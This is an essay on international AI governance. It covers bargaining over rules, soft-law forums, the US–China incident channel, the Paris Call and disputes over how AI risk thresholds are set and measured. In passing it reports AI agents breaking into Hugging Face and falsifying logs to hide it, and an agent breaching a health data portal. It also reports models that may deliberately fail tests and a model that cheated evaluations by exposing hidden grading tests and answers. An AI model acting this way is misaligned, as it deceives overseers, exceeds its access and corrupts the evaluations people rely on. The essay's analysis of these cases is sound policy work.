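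The policy writer Anton Leicht opens *The Early Death of International AI Governance* with an example of changed interests, the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty. The naval race had continued for four years after the First World War despite its costs, and in his account it stopped only when the British could no longer afford it and the Americans had little further need for ships. Stein, in the introduction to his 1990 book, similarly thinks that when states race for relative advantage, arms control can resolve the race only if one of them is prepared to accept an inferior position.

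Compensation can work if the other side values the rule highly enough. It can't work with the numbers in the table, because B gains 1 from mutual restraint and A loses 1, so compensating A would use up B's whole gain. If B valued mutual restraint at 5, it could pay A 2 and both would be better off by 1 than with no rule. But A might then take the money and carry on in secret, so the states would again need inspectors to enforce the rule.

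### Interests and facts

A might be refusing the rule because of a mistaken belief. Suppose A values an unlimited race at 4 minus 20 times the probability of a disaster. If it thinks that probability is 5%, it values the race at 3 and prefers it to mutual restraint at 2, as in the table. If it thinks the probability is 15%, it values the race at 1 and wants the rule. A's interests are the same in both cases, and only its estimate of the probability differs.

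Fearon lists scientific and technical disagreement as an obstacle separate from bargaining. He also notes that wider scientific agreement can reveal deals that leaders had not seen, and gives the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as an example. Better evidence about models could do this for AI. It would do much less to resolve the disagreement between the two states in the threshold table, which might agree exactly on the danger and still prefer different thresholds because of where their companies' models fall.

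In real disputes over thresholds, disagreement about the science is hard to separate from disagreement about interests. A government that dislikes a rule for commercial reasons will often find it more respectable to question the science. Fearon cites work by James Morrow showing that conflict over who gains can interfere with pooling information, even when everyone would benefit from doing so. A rough test is to ask what scientific result would change a government's position. If none would, the disagreement is probably about interests.

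### Two pessimists and the seven tasks

Leicht argues that people who work on AI safety wrongly treat international governance as a coordination problem. He says they believe that some well-designed regime could in principle satisfy everyone's preferences, and that the task is to find it. That definition of "coordination" covers the format, threshold and restraint tables, since in each of them both states prefer some common rule to none. Leicht is therefore claiming that the states are in deadlock. This loose use of "coordination" is common. Dasdan (2025), in the preliminary working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, calls AI governance a coordination failure, but in his model each developer does better by racing, whatever the others do, which makes it an enforcement problem.

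Leicht argues that the United States can regulate its own companies without anyone's help and wants little from other countries on AI. He thinks both it and China would find verification too politically damaging, and that smaller powers have no leverage over either. He adds that governments disagree about how much AI matters, and that their views will keep shifting during the years it takes to conclude a treaty. He therefore expects narrow deals in response to particular shocks, and wants experts to have modular proposals ready for them.

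Chatham House, a policy institute in London, likewise sees a "fundamental misalignment among the main players" at the frontier and thinks that rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis. It cites as precedents the nuclear safety rules that followed the Chernobyl disaster and the capital requirements that followed the 2008 financial crash. However, it accepts that limited coordination is possible in narrow domains.

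How far these claims hold depends on the task.

Shared science is the easiest case because it requires no promises about conduct, and Leicht even wants more of it. He thinks governments that lag in understanding AI would act unpredictably in a crisis, and that outreach to them should begin early.

Measurement is mostly a coordination problem, though rarely as pure a one as in the format table. Shaffer and Pollack, drawing on Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe, observe that almost any international standard suits some firms and forces others to adapt. A laboratory that has built its tools around one protocol will prefer that protocol, but this is a mild distributive disagreement. Both pessimists overstate their case if they mean it to apply to measurement. Leicht's objection has force when a test requires a developer to reveal secrets, such as how much computing power it used in training.

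Agreeing on a format for disclosure is a coordination problem, but the content requires enforcement, because a company with an alarming result gains by leaving it out while its rivals publish theirs.

Incident notification divides in the same way, since each government would like to hear about the other's accidents and keep some of its own quiet. Still, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel, so they were not deadlocked on this task. Before that agreement, Leicht had doubted that Washington would want anything on AI beyond bilateral deal-making. A two-country channel is consistent with his forecast, though it counts against any reading of it in which the great powers have nothing to agree about.

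Whether governments are deadlocked over a threshold depends on what it is for. Leicht says that the United States has no regulatory standard to export and does not want other countries to regulate more. If so, a general threshold for testing frontier models is deadlocked, and giving a body authority to set it would achieve nothing, because Washington would not take part. Disagreement about where to set the alert threshold for the US–China channel is more likely to be distributive, because both governments want the channel and it is hard to run one without some idea of when to use it.

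Leicht is most persuasive on verification. Inspectors might need access to model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) or to the confidential institutions that oversee them, at a time when both powers are guarding their leading models closely. In the restraint table, if inspection reduces each state's payoff from mutual compliance by 1.5 per period, compliance is worth 1.5 and an open race is worth 2, so two states that both wanted the rule would no longer want it. Less burdensome and less intrusive methods could therefore end a deadlock as well as catch cheats. Leicht accepts that verification has become more technically feasible, but he doubts that rivals this suspicious of each other would agree to it.

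Chatham House's claim best fits joint enforcement of limits on frontier models, but it covers two different problems. The first is deadlock, since Chatham House says that countries chasing growth will not accept regulatory friction. The second is enforcement, since it also says that geopolitical rivals cannot trust mutual constraints on military capabilities. Inspectors might ease this second problem. The export controls on chips do not require agreement.

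Even here, a lack of agreement does not prove that the states have no interest in common. Fearon argues that a state holding out for better terms can look exactly like one that wants no deal. He is answering Kenneth Oye, whom he quotes as advising observers to suspect deadlock first whenever they see conflict. In the studies Fearon reviews of failed arms, trade and finance talks, both sides usually lost something when the talks failed, and hard bargaining over relative advantage was a large part of the reason for the failure. An outsider can learn more from how a government responds to a changed offer. If it proposes its own terms, there may be a rule it would accept.

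## Tasks that non-binding forums can do

Governments already use non-binding forums for shared science, measurement, disclosure and incident notification. The forums have published a good deal on science and measurement. Companies have disclosed unevenly, and the United States and China plan to set up a channel for incident notification but have not agreed on what counts as an incident.

### Shared science

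The report that Bengio chairs is now called the International AI Safety Report, and its second full edition appeared in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed. Governments and international organisations nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers keep full discretion over the content. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, government delegates approve the summaries for policymakers line by line. That procedure is slow, but a government finds it awkward to disown a sentence that its own delegate approved. Governments can more easily ignore the AI report because they don't have to approve its text.

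The International AI Safety Report reviews research and recommends no policies. The 2026 edition reported that models had become better at telling a test from real use, so testers may miss dangerous capabilities before release. Anyone who sets a threshold needs to know this. The report leaves it to governments to decide what a developer should do about it.

The UN's scientific panel works under a similar restriction. When the General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, it asked for an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report and excluded military uses of AI from the mandate. In February 2026, the United States voted against appointing the panel's 40 members, but the panel started work anyway. Unlike an inspectorate, a scientific body can keep working without a powerful state's support, because it doesn't need anyone's permission to read published research.

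In July 2026, days before the UN's AI summit in Geneva, the panel said that the evidence governments need might arrive too late to use, as Stokel-Walker reported. Expert panels can do little about one cause of this delay, which is that much of the evidence about the most capable models belongs to the companies that build them. Neither panel can make a company hand it over. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, a paper for the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, complained that policymakers either lacked information or depended on research by companies whose first duty is to their shareholders. They wrote before either panel existed, and the panels have since improved the supply of independent summaries far more than that of independent data.

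The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva that same month. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, told the summit audience that agreement among 193 member states was "almost impossible". The UN then launched a separate AI for Good Global Commission with more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE. According to Stokel-Walker, its job is to widen access, build trust and narrow digital divides, and neither the US nor the Chinese government is a member. It is modelled on a broadband commission from 2010, which has advocated for 15 years while a quarter of the world's population remains offline. This is weak evidence against non-binding forums, because nobody knows how many people would be offline without that commission, but it does show that a commission with no money or powers of its own can only urge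 others to act.

### Measurement

The International Network joins the testing institutes of Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. China isn't a member. For the Network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They assessed its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when it should have answered from a supplied text.

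Singapore led a larger exercise, which the institutes wrote up in June 2025. They tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, on five kinds of harm. The safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The institutes also used a language model to judge the answers automatically, and concluded that people still had to check its scores. In a third exercise, in July 2025, they tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. They examined whether agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud, and how well they could attack computer systems. They also studied how an agent's score changes with the settings a tester picks.

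The institutes ran these exercises mainly to learn how to test, and they didn't rank the models. They shared prompts, translations and scoring instructions but set no pass mark. This is roughly what one would expect from a focal point. An institute that adopts the common method gives up very little and can compare its results with those of nine others.

The choice of models made cooperation easier too. Outsiders can download the weights of Llama, Mistral Large and Gemma, so the institutes could test these models without the developers' help. To test a model that a company keeps on its own servers, an institute has to ask the company for access, and the Network can't overrule a refusal.

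A second effort is under way at the ITU, where supporters of the F.748.44 recommendation are turning it into a testing system. Stokel-Walker reported that the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads this work. Bilel Jamoussi, the deputy director of the ITU's standardization bureau, called standards the most practical entry point for cooperation on AI governance. Philippe Metzger, who heads the International Electrotechnical Commission, another standards body, said firms adopt standards voluntarily because they gain credibility, access to markets and easier financing.

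If the two efforts diverge, no body has authority to settle which test counts, and a developer could quote whichever result makes its model look better. This is a nuisance when a test only informs people, since a careful reader can look at both results. It becomes a serious problem once a legal duty depends on the score, because each side then has a reason to insist on its own test.

### Disclosure

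The G7 adopted its Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. The code lists 11 actions, such as identifying risks before release and reporting publicly on what a system can and can't do. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, added a questionnaire that companies can use to report how they carry out the code. The questions cover topics such as risk assessment, security and incident handling. Twenty organisations had published answers by the end of the first round that April.

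The questionnaire gives companies a common format, so readers can compare their answers to the same question and see which companies haven't replied. But the companies describe their own conduct, and the OECD has no power to inspect them, so readers can mistake a well-written answer for good practice.

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Each framework was to state the thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. Governments at the Seoul summit separately pledged to work on thresholds too.

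Twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies quantified the risk they would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development.

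The criteria set a high standard, so a score of 35% doesn't mean that a company broke 65% of its promises. Several of the researchers also work at SaferAI, a French organisation that wants stricter risk management. The missing pause thresholds are harder to excuse, because setting them is close to the main commitments the companies made in Seoul.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues scored conduct as well as documents. They wrote a detailed rubric for each of eight promises that companies had made to the US government in 2023, then scored 16 companies on what those companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for securing model weights against theft was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it.

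These pledges predate Seoul, but they are similar in kind, and many of the same companies made them. The low security scores have an innocent explanation, at least in part. A company may protect its weights well but say little about how, since details would help a thief, and a rubric based on public information would still give it a low score. But an outsider deciding whether to trust the pledge can't distinguish that company from a careless one that discloses just as little.

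### Incident notification

Xi Jinping and President Biden made an earlier promise on AI in 2024, agreeing that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In May 2026, Xi and Trump agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired a first round in September, as UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports, and Xi and Trump approved the incident channel later that month.

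The two governments left the important terms open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The governments even differed on Washington's new name for AI. The White House said both sides had adopted it, while the Chinese foreign ministry, in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, said only that it respected the American wording. That difference can remain because nothing practical depends on the name. But the governments need a shared definition of "incident", because an official has to decide whether to use the channel.

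Specialists who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, proposed different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested one government should notify the other when an autonomous agent gains unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and thought both leaders should quickly be told of anything affecting nuclear command.

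Two incidents from 2026 show how much the choice of trigger matters. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise, and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Triolo's trigger would cover this incident, but Chan's might not, since no hospital or power station stopped working. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Even Triolo's broader trigger would miss that breach because it happened outside the United States and China, though officials in Beijing would surely have wanted to know about it.

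Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which carries a preview by an account linked to Chinese state television, lists what China and the United States still had to agree on. They had to decide what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They also had to settle which events to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. The preview warned against leaving all this to an oral understanding. Consequences for failing to report would go well beyond anything either government has announced.

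Some of the channel's uses need no penalties. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how one government could assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. Both governments would want a call giving that assurance to go through, and both benefit from agreeing beforehand who answers. The listener might not believe the caller, because a government that had ordered the attack would give the same assurance. Logs or technical details might help, but they are also what security agencies are least willing to share.

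Reporting an embarrassing accident that the other side hasn't noticed is harder still. Triolo pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. A non-binding channel between states would therefore depend on binding domestic rules. Without them, officials in Washington or Beijing may not know that they have something to report.

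The November meetings did little to define the terms. On 10 November Bessent told a meeting of the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the dialogue to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also confirmed the plan for a direct warning channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said both men saw at least minimal safeguards as a good thing. Asked what those would be, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

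Bessent then announced an agreement on military AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first describes it as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later as a rule that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. A drone that selects its own target would break the first version but perhaps not the second. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put the agreement into a written statement after the talks, so no one can check the wording.

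The dialogue was due to meet again separately. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system. UDN reported before the meeting that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date, so its article can't show whether the meeting took place or what came of it.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested to a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations that the modest September results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. If he is right, the channel may still be worth having for reassurance in a crisis, but neither side should count on learning through it about accidents the other would prefer to hide.

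### The Paris Call

President Macron of France gathered about 50 participants, in Paris and by video, on 9 November 2026. The meeting's declaration touches on all four tasks and covers both companies and governments. ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, summarised the commitments from the French presidency's communiqué.

Governments, developers and researchers agreed to use the International Network's work to set up a common framework for evaluating risks, especially those from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. They also agreed to strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents, and to study whether to create a special mechanism for international cooperation. Governments planned confidential channels for whistleblowers, and policymakers promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm. Developers promised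 to publish what they know about their systems' capabilities, limits and risks, and to make it easier for qualified independent experts to test them. They also promised to build ways to interrupt their models and to strengthen internal oversight.

Some of these promises are much more demanding than others. A government can keep a promise to "study" a mechanism by commissioning a paper, while a developer that lets outsiders test an unreleased model may have to delay the release because of what it learns.

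Six governments signed on the day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) reports that the Canadian prime minister's office also listed ten companies and four civil-society organisations, including SaferAI. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The version the Dutch government published lists nine governments and nine companies. The Call is open to new signatures, which could explain the extra governments but not the missing company.

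More parties attended than signed, although Macron wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments "from everyone", in NDTV (2026)'s translation. *KI-Risiken*, by the German news agency dpa-AFX, listed participants and signatories separately. The leaders of the United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone attended but were not among the six original signatories. Bessent attended for the United States, which did not sign, and the list of participants included no official EU representative. China, Google and Meta did not sign, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted.

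Some attendees were pursuing other plans. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to take AI to the G20, where Britain holds the presidency in 2027. The Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, favoured more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could supervise models in different ways. She seems to support measuring risk in common without adopting a common rule.

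The French communiqué included no timetable or system of sanctions, according to Libnanews. Without a deadline, even an easy promise such as a public repository could remain a plan for years, and a developer can put off outside testing indefinitely while still saying that it intends to comply.

The list of companies also makes the Call look slightly stronger than it is. Black Forest Labs makes image generators, Synthesia makes video avatars, and Hugging Face mostly hosts other people's models, so a promise to be able to interrupt a frontier model places almost no burden on them. But OpenAI and Anthropic do build frontier models, so they had something to lose by signing.

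### The case for starting without a treaty

Wallach and colleagues make the case for soft forums without claiming that they are as good as a treaty. They say outright that a treaty would be preferable. Their argument is that AI can't wait for one, and that most of the work doesn't need one. They describe five parts of an international system:

- a neutral technical body that tracks which standards and practices are gaining acceptance
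- a body with limited enforcement powers
- tools for certifying that organisations conform to standards
- technology to support audits and other oversight
- a Global AI Observatory linking scientists and policymakers

In their view, only the body with enforcement powers requires a treaty. The observatory would benefit from a treaty, or at least a formal resolution, but could start without either.

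Some writers use "soft law" more broadly than Guzman and Meyer, to include insurance requirements and conditions for publishing research. This broader definition helps them answer the complaint that soft law can't be enforced, because an insurer can refuse to cover an untested system and a journal can reject a paper whose authors ignored safety procedures. Such pressure works best on firms that need insurance or publication, and the richest developers may not need either.

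Non-binding arrangements can also help states prepare for binding ones by letting them try out commitments before formalising them. Wallach and colleagues cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948 without binding force. It is a fair precedent for this approach, but the process was slow. States did not adopt the two main treaties that turned the declaration into obligations until 1966, and the treaties took another decade to come into force.

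Events since 2023 support the case in part. The International Network has given governments shared experience of testing, which any later inspector would need. The Seoul commitments led twelve companies to write down safety policies, some for the first time, and lawmakers in the EU and California have since built rules around such documents. But Wallach and colleagues complained that there was no comprehensive international register of AI incidents, and three years later the signatories of the Paris Call were still promising better incident reporting.

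Some of the benefit is hard to measure and would not appear in a scorecard of pledges. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic aim for American and Chinese officials was to begin a conversation about how each side sees the risks. If such a conversation corrects one government's mistaken estimate of the danger, it can make it possible for the two to resolve a deadlock.

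### When a pledge becomes expensive

The strength of soft law is best judged by cases in which a company had something to lose by keeping its promise, because it might have kept other promises anyway. Google faced such a case in March 2025, when it made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, available to the public without publishing a safety report on it. A first, short document followed weeks later. Google maintained that the release was experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied.

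The delay was short and did no known damage. But Google and its critics disagreed about whether an "experimental" release to the public counted as a release under Google's promise, and no body had authority to settle the question, so it went unresolved.

Companies can also change a promise before it binds them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A company that announces such a change hasn't deceived anyone, but other companies that relied on the old promise have no say in the decision.

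Governments more often avoid this by staying out. Olson recalls in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe* that about 60 countries signed the declaration of the February 2025 summit, which she describes as vague and mostly about economic opportunity. The United States still declined, and Vice President Vance warned there against excessive regulation. The United Kingdom also declined, because it thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance. Weakening the declaration until it asked for almost nothing did not bring in the United States, which has the leading companies, and it helped to drive away the United Kingdom, which wanted more.

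This makes it harder to judge success from compliance rates. If companies that would find a promise burdensome don't make it, the signatories will look more compliant than the industry as a whole is. The studies by Stelling and by Wang and their colleagues also measure companies at only one point in time. They can show that companies do worse on weight security and pause thresholds than on less burdensome promises, but not that a growing burden caused any one company to fall short.

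There is some evidence on the other side. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call in November 2026, after a year in which agents built on OpenAI's models had embarrassed the company. Nobody could have compelled either company to sign. Both have their own reasons to want rivals held to a common standard, and a reputation for safety is worth money to them. Those motives may last for years, but Google and Meta have similar incentives and have not signed so far.

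## Thresholds and the ways they come to be disputed

Disputes about thresholds often resemble the one over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two governments can accept the same threshold and still reach opposite conclusions about a particular model, because applying the threshold requires several further decisions. Those decisions differ partly according to what the threshold counts.

### Four kinds of threshold

Laws on frontier models usually set their first threshold by the computing power used to train a model. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York's RAISE Act, which the state will enforce from January 2027, both set it at 10^26.

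A developer can work out how many operations a training run will use before starting it. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, developers are expected under the recitals of the EU Act to know in advance that they will cross the threshold, since large training runs take so much planning. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concedes that regulating dangerous capabilities themselves would be more direct. But developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even after release, so governments use computing power as a proxy. The proxy is rough and gets worse with time because the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling.

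A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, such as guiding a novice through making a known pathogen. This is much closer to what people fear, but it is harder to test. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that small changes to a prompt can shift a model's score considerably, and that nobody can list every dangerous capability beforehand. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes may still be harmless, since answering questions about biology doesn't show that it could help an amateur build a weapon. Failing such a test is now weaker evidence of safety than it was, because models have become better at recognising tests and might fail one deliberately.

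Risk thresholds combine the size of a harm with its probability. American nuclear regulators, for example, use a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. A risk threshold can take safeguards into account, so a capable model behind strong protections may fall below it while a weaker, unprotected one does not. Such thresholds are harder to apply to frontier models than to reactors because frontier models have almost no operating records, while reactors have decades of them.

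California's definition of "catastrophic risk" is fairly precise about the harm but vague about its probability. A model must contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk need only be "foreseeable and material". McKay's *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks* reports that New York's legislature first chose 100 deaths or $1 billion. The state later adopted California's definition. The number of deaths was evidently easy to negotiate, but a number for the probability would have been much harder to defend, and neither state tried to set one.

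The last kind is the incident threshold, which imposes a duty once a specified event has happened. It requires no forecast, but it applies too late to prevent the event. California requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

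It is unclear whether the July attack on Hugging Face would qualify. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so only the fourth kind could apply. The agents falsified logs, but they did so during a safety exercise, and lawyers could dispute whether the exercise was designed to elicit deception, whether OpenAI was the party deceived and how much the episode revealed about catastrophic risk. The statute's whistleblower provisions contain a second definition, which also covers unauthorized access to a model's weights that leads only to property loss.

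### Where agreement stops

To set and apply a threshold, the parties have to agree on where it lies, how to measure a model against it, whether a given model has crossed it, and what follows if it has. They can agree on any one of these and still disagree about the next.

Advocates of an AI treaty mostly agree that its threshold should be measured in training operations, but they disagree widely about the number. Scholefield and her co-authors found proposals at 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 operations. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI used about 2 × 10^21 operations to train GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely keep a story going, and 2 × 10^25 to train GPT-4. The lowest threshold would therefore cover GPT-2, while the highest would exclude almost every model before GPT-4. This 10,000-fold range reflects different views of how dangerous AI is and how much caution is justified.

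Even if countries agreed on a threshold of 10^26 operations, they would still have to decide which operations count. Some experts would count only pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, while others would add the later stages or even the computing used to run the finished model. California includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold in California, with a total of 1.2 × 10^26, but not in a country that counted only pre-training.

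Even when a threshold and the method for measuring it are fixed, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed it. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, no current foundation model exceeds 10^26 operations, and the threshold is several orders of magnitude beyond the current generation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, estimates that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 both exceeded it. Epoch's account is more believable, since GPT-4 was already within a factor of five of the threshold in 2023. But companies seldom publish their operation counts, so outsiders have to estimate them from the number of chips and the length of the training run.

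The consequences of crossing a threshold can also be disputed. In the EU, a model that crosses the computing threshold is only presumed to have "high impact capabilities" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a developer can admit crossing the threshold and still contest the classification by showing that its model lacks such capabilities. A dispute can therefore move from the amount of computing used to the model's capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold.

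California and New York define a frontier model identically but attach different duties to it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* compares the two laws. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York, though both states allow only 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York can seek up to $3 million for each repeated violation, three times California's maximum. A company can comply with both laws by following the stricter rule. If two governments disagreed about whether crossing a threshold should halt a release, the conflict would be harder to resolve.

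### The lines developers draw for themselves

Both American states let companies set their own capability thresholds. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that defines its thresholds for catastrophic risk, and must then comply with it. The three best-known frameworks use different scales.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, given tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. Reasonable testers could disagree about how many systems count as "many" and which ones are hardened.

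OpenAI first treated a launch as High in this field in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex, and described this as a precaution. It accepted the consequences of crossing the threshold without deciding whether the model had crossed it, which is sensible when tests are inconclusive. In August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first Critical model. This rating did not prevent release, and the rollout began two days later. OpenAI restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced requests.

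Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold covers help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. These findings are compatible because uplift alone doesn't amount to the capability that CB-2 describes. But a government that considered such uplift intolerable would have set the threshold lower.

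Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds mitigations. Its early-warning tests should raise an alert before a model reaches such a level. A model can therefore set off the alert without having reached the level, and Google then has to judge how close the model is to it.

In all three cases the company makes the determination. It may hire outside testers and publish its reasons, but an outsider who disagrees has no way to appeal. California offers a partial remedy by allowing its Attorney General, and nobody else, to sue a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about it, for up to $1 million per violation. The ban on misleading statements exempts those made reasonably and in good faith, which probably covers most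 honest errors about a test result. A developer can also set a lenient threshold and still comply with its own framework.

Independent testers can at least disagree in public, within limits. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, examined whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol met another of OpenAI's thresholds, the Critical level for AI self-improvement. That level requires, roughly, a model that can fully automate AI research or make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. METR believed that the model fell short. However, METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR said that the two had an informal understanding that the review was for confidentiality, and that the review had not changed METR's conclusions. It acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked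 conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Cheating complicated the measurement, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would be graded on. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

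METR calculated the time horizon under each of the three obvious ways to score an attempt like this. The figures show what would happen under a hypothetical treaty that required special safeguards for any model with a horizon above 24 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Best estimate | 95% confidence interval | Above 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
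| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – | Yes |

The scoring rule for attempts that exploit a hole in the test determines the result, and each rule has a rationale. METR normally counts these attempts as failures, which makes sense if the question is whether the model can do the work it was given. But if the worry is that a model might break out of restrictions, finding a hole in the test is close to the ability evaluators want to detect, and counting it as failure makes a more dangerous model look weaker. Discarding the attempts avoids choosing between these views, but it left METR without data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

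The results range widely, from roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* observed, to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. A government that wanted the model on the market would find good reasons for the rule that gives the lowest result, and a rival government would find equally good reasons for the rule that gives the highest, without either having to lie about the data.

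Agreeing on a scoring rule would still not settle whether the treaty covers the model, because both confidence intervals in the table include the 24-hour threshold. If the treaty applied whenever a model might be above the threshold, this model would be covered even with cheating counted as failure, because that interval reaches 40 hours. If it applied only when testers were confident that a model was above the threshold, this model would not be covered even with the cheating discarded, because that interval begins at 13 hours.

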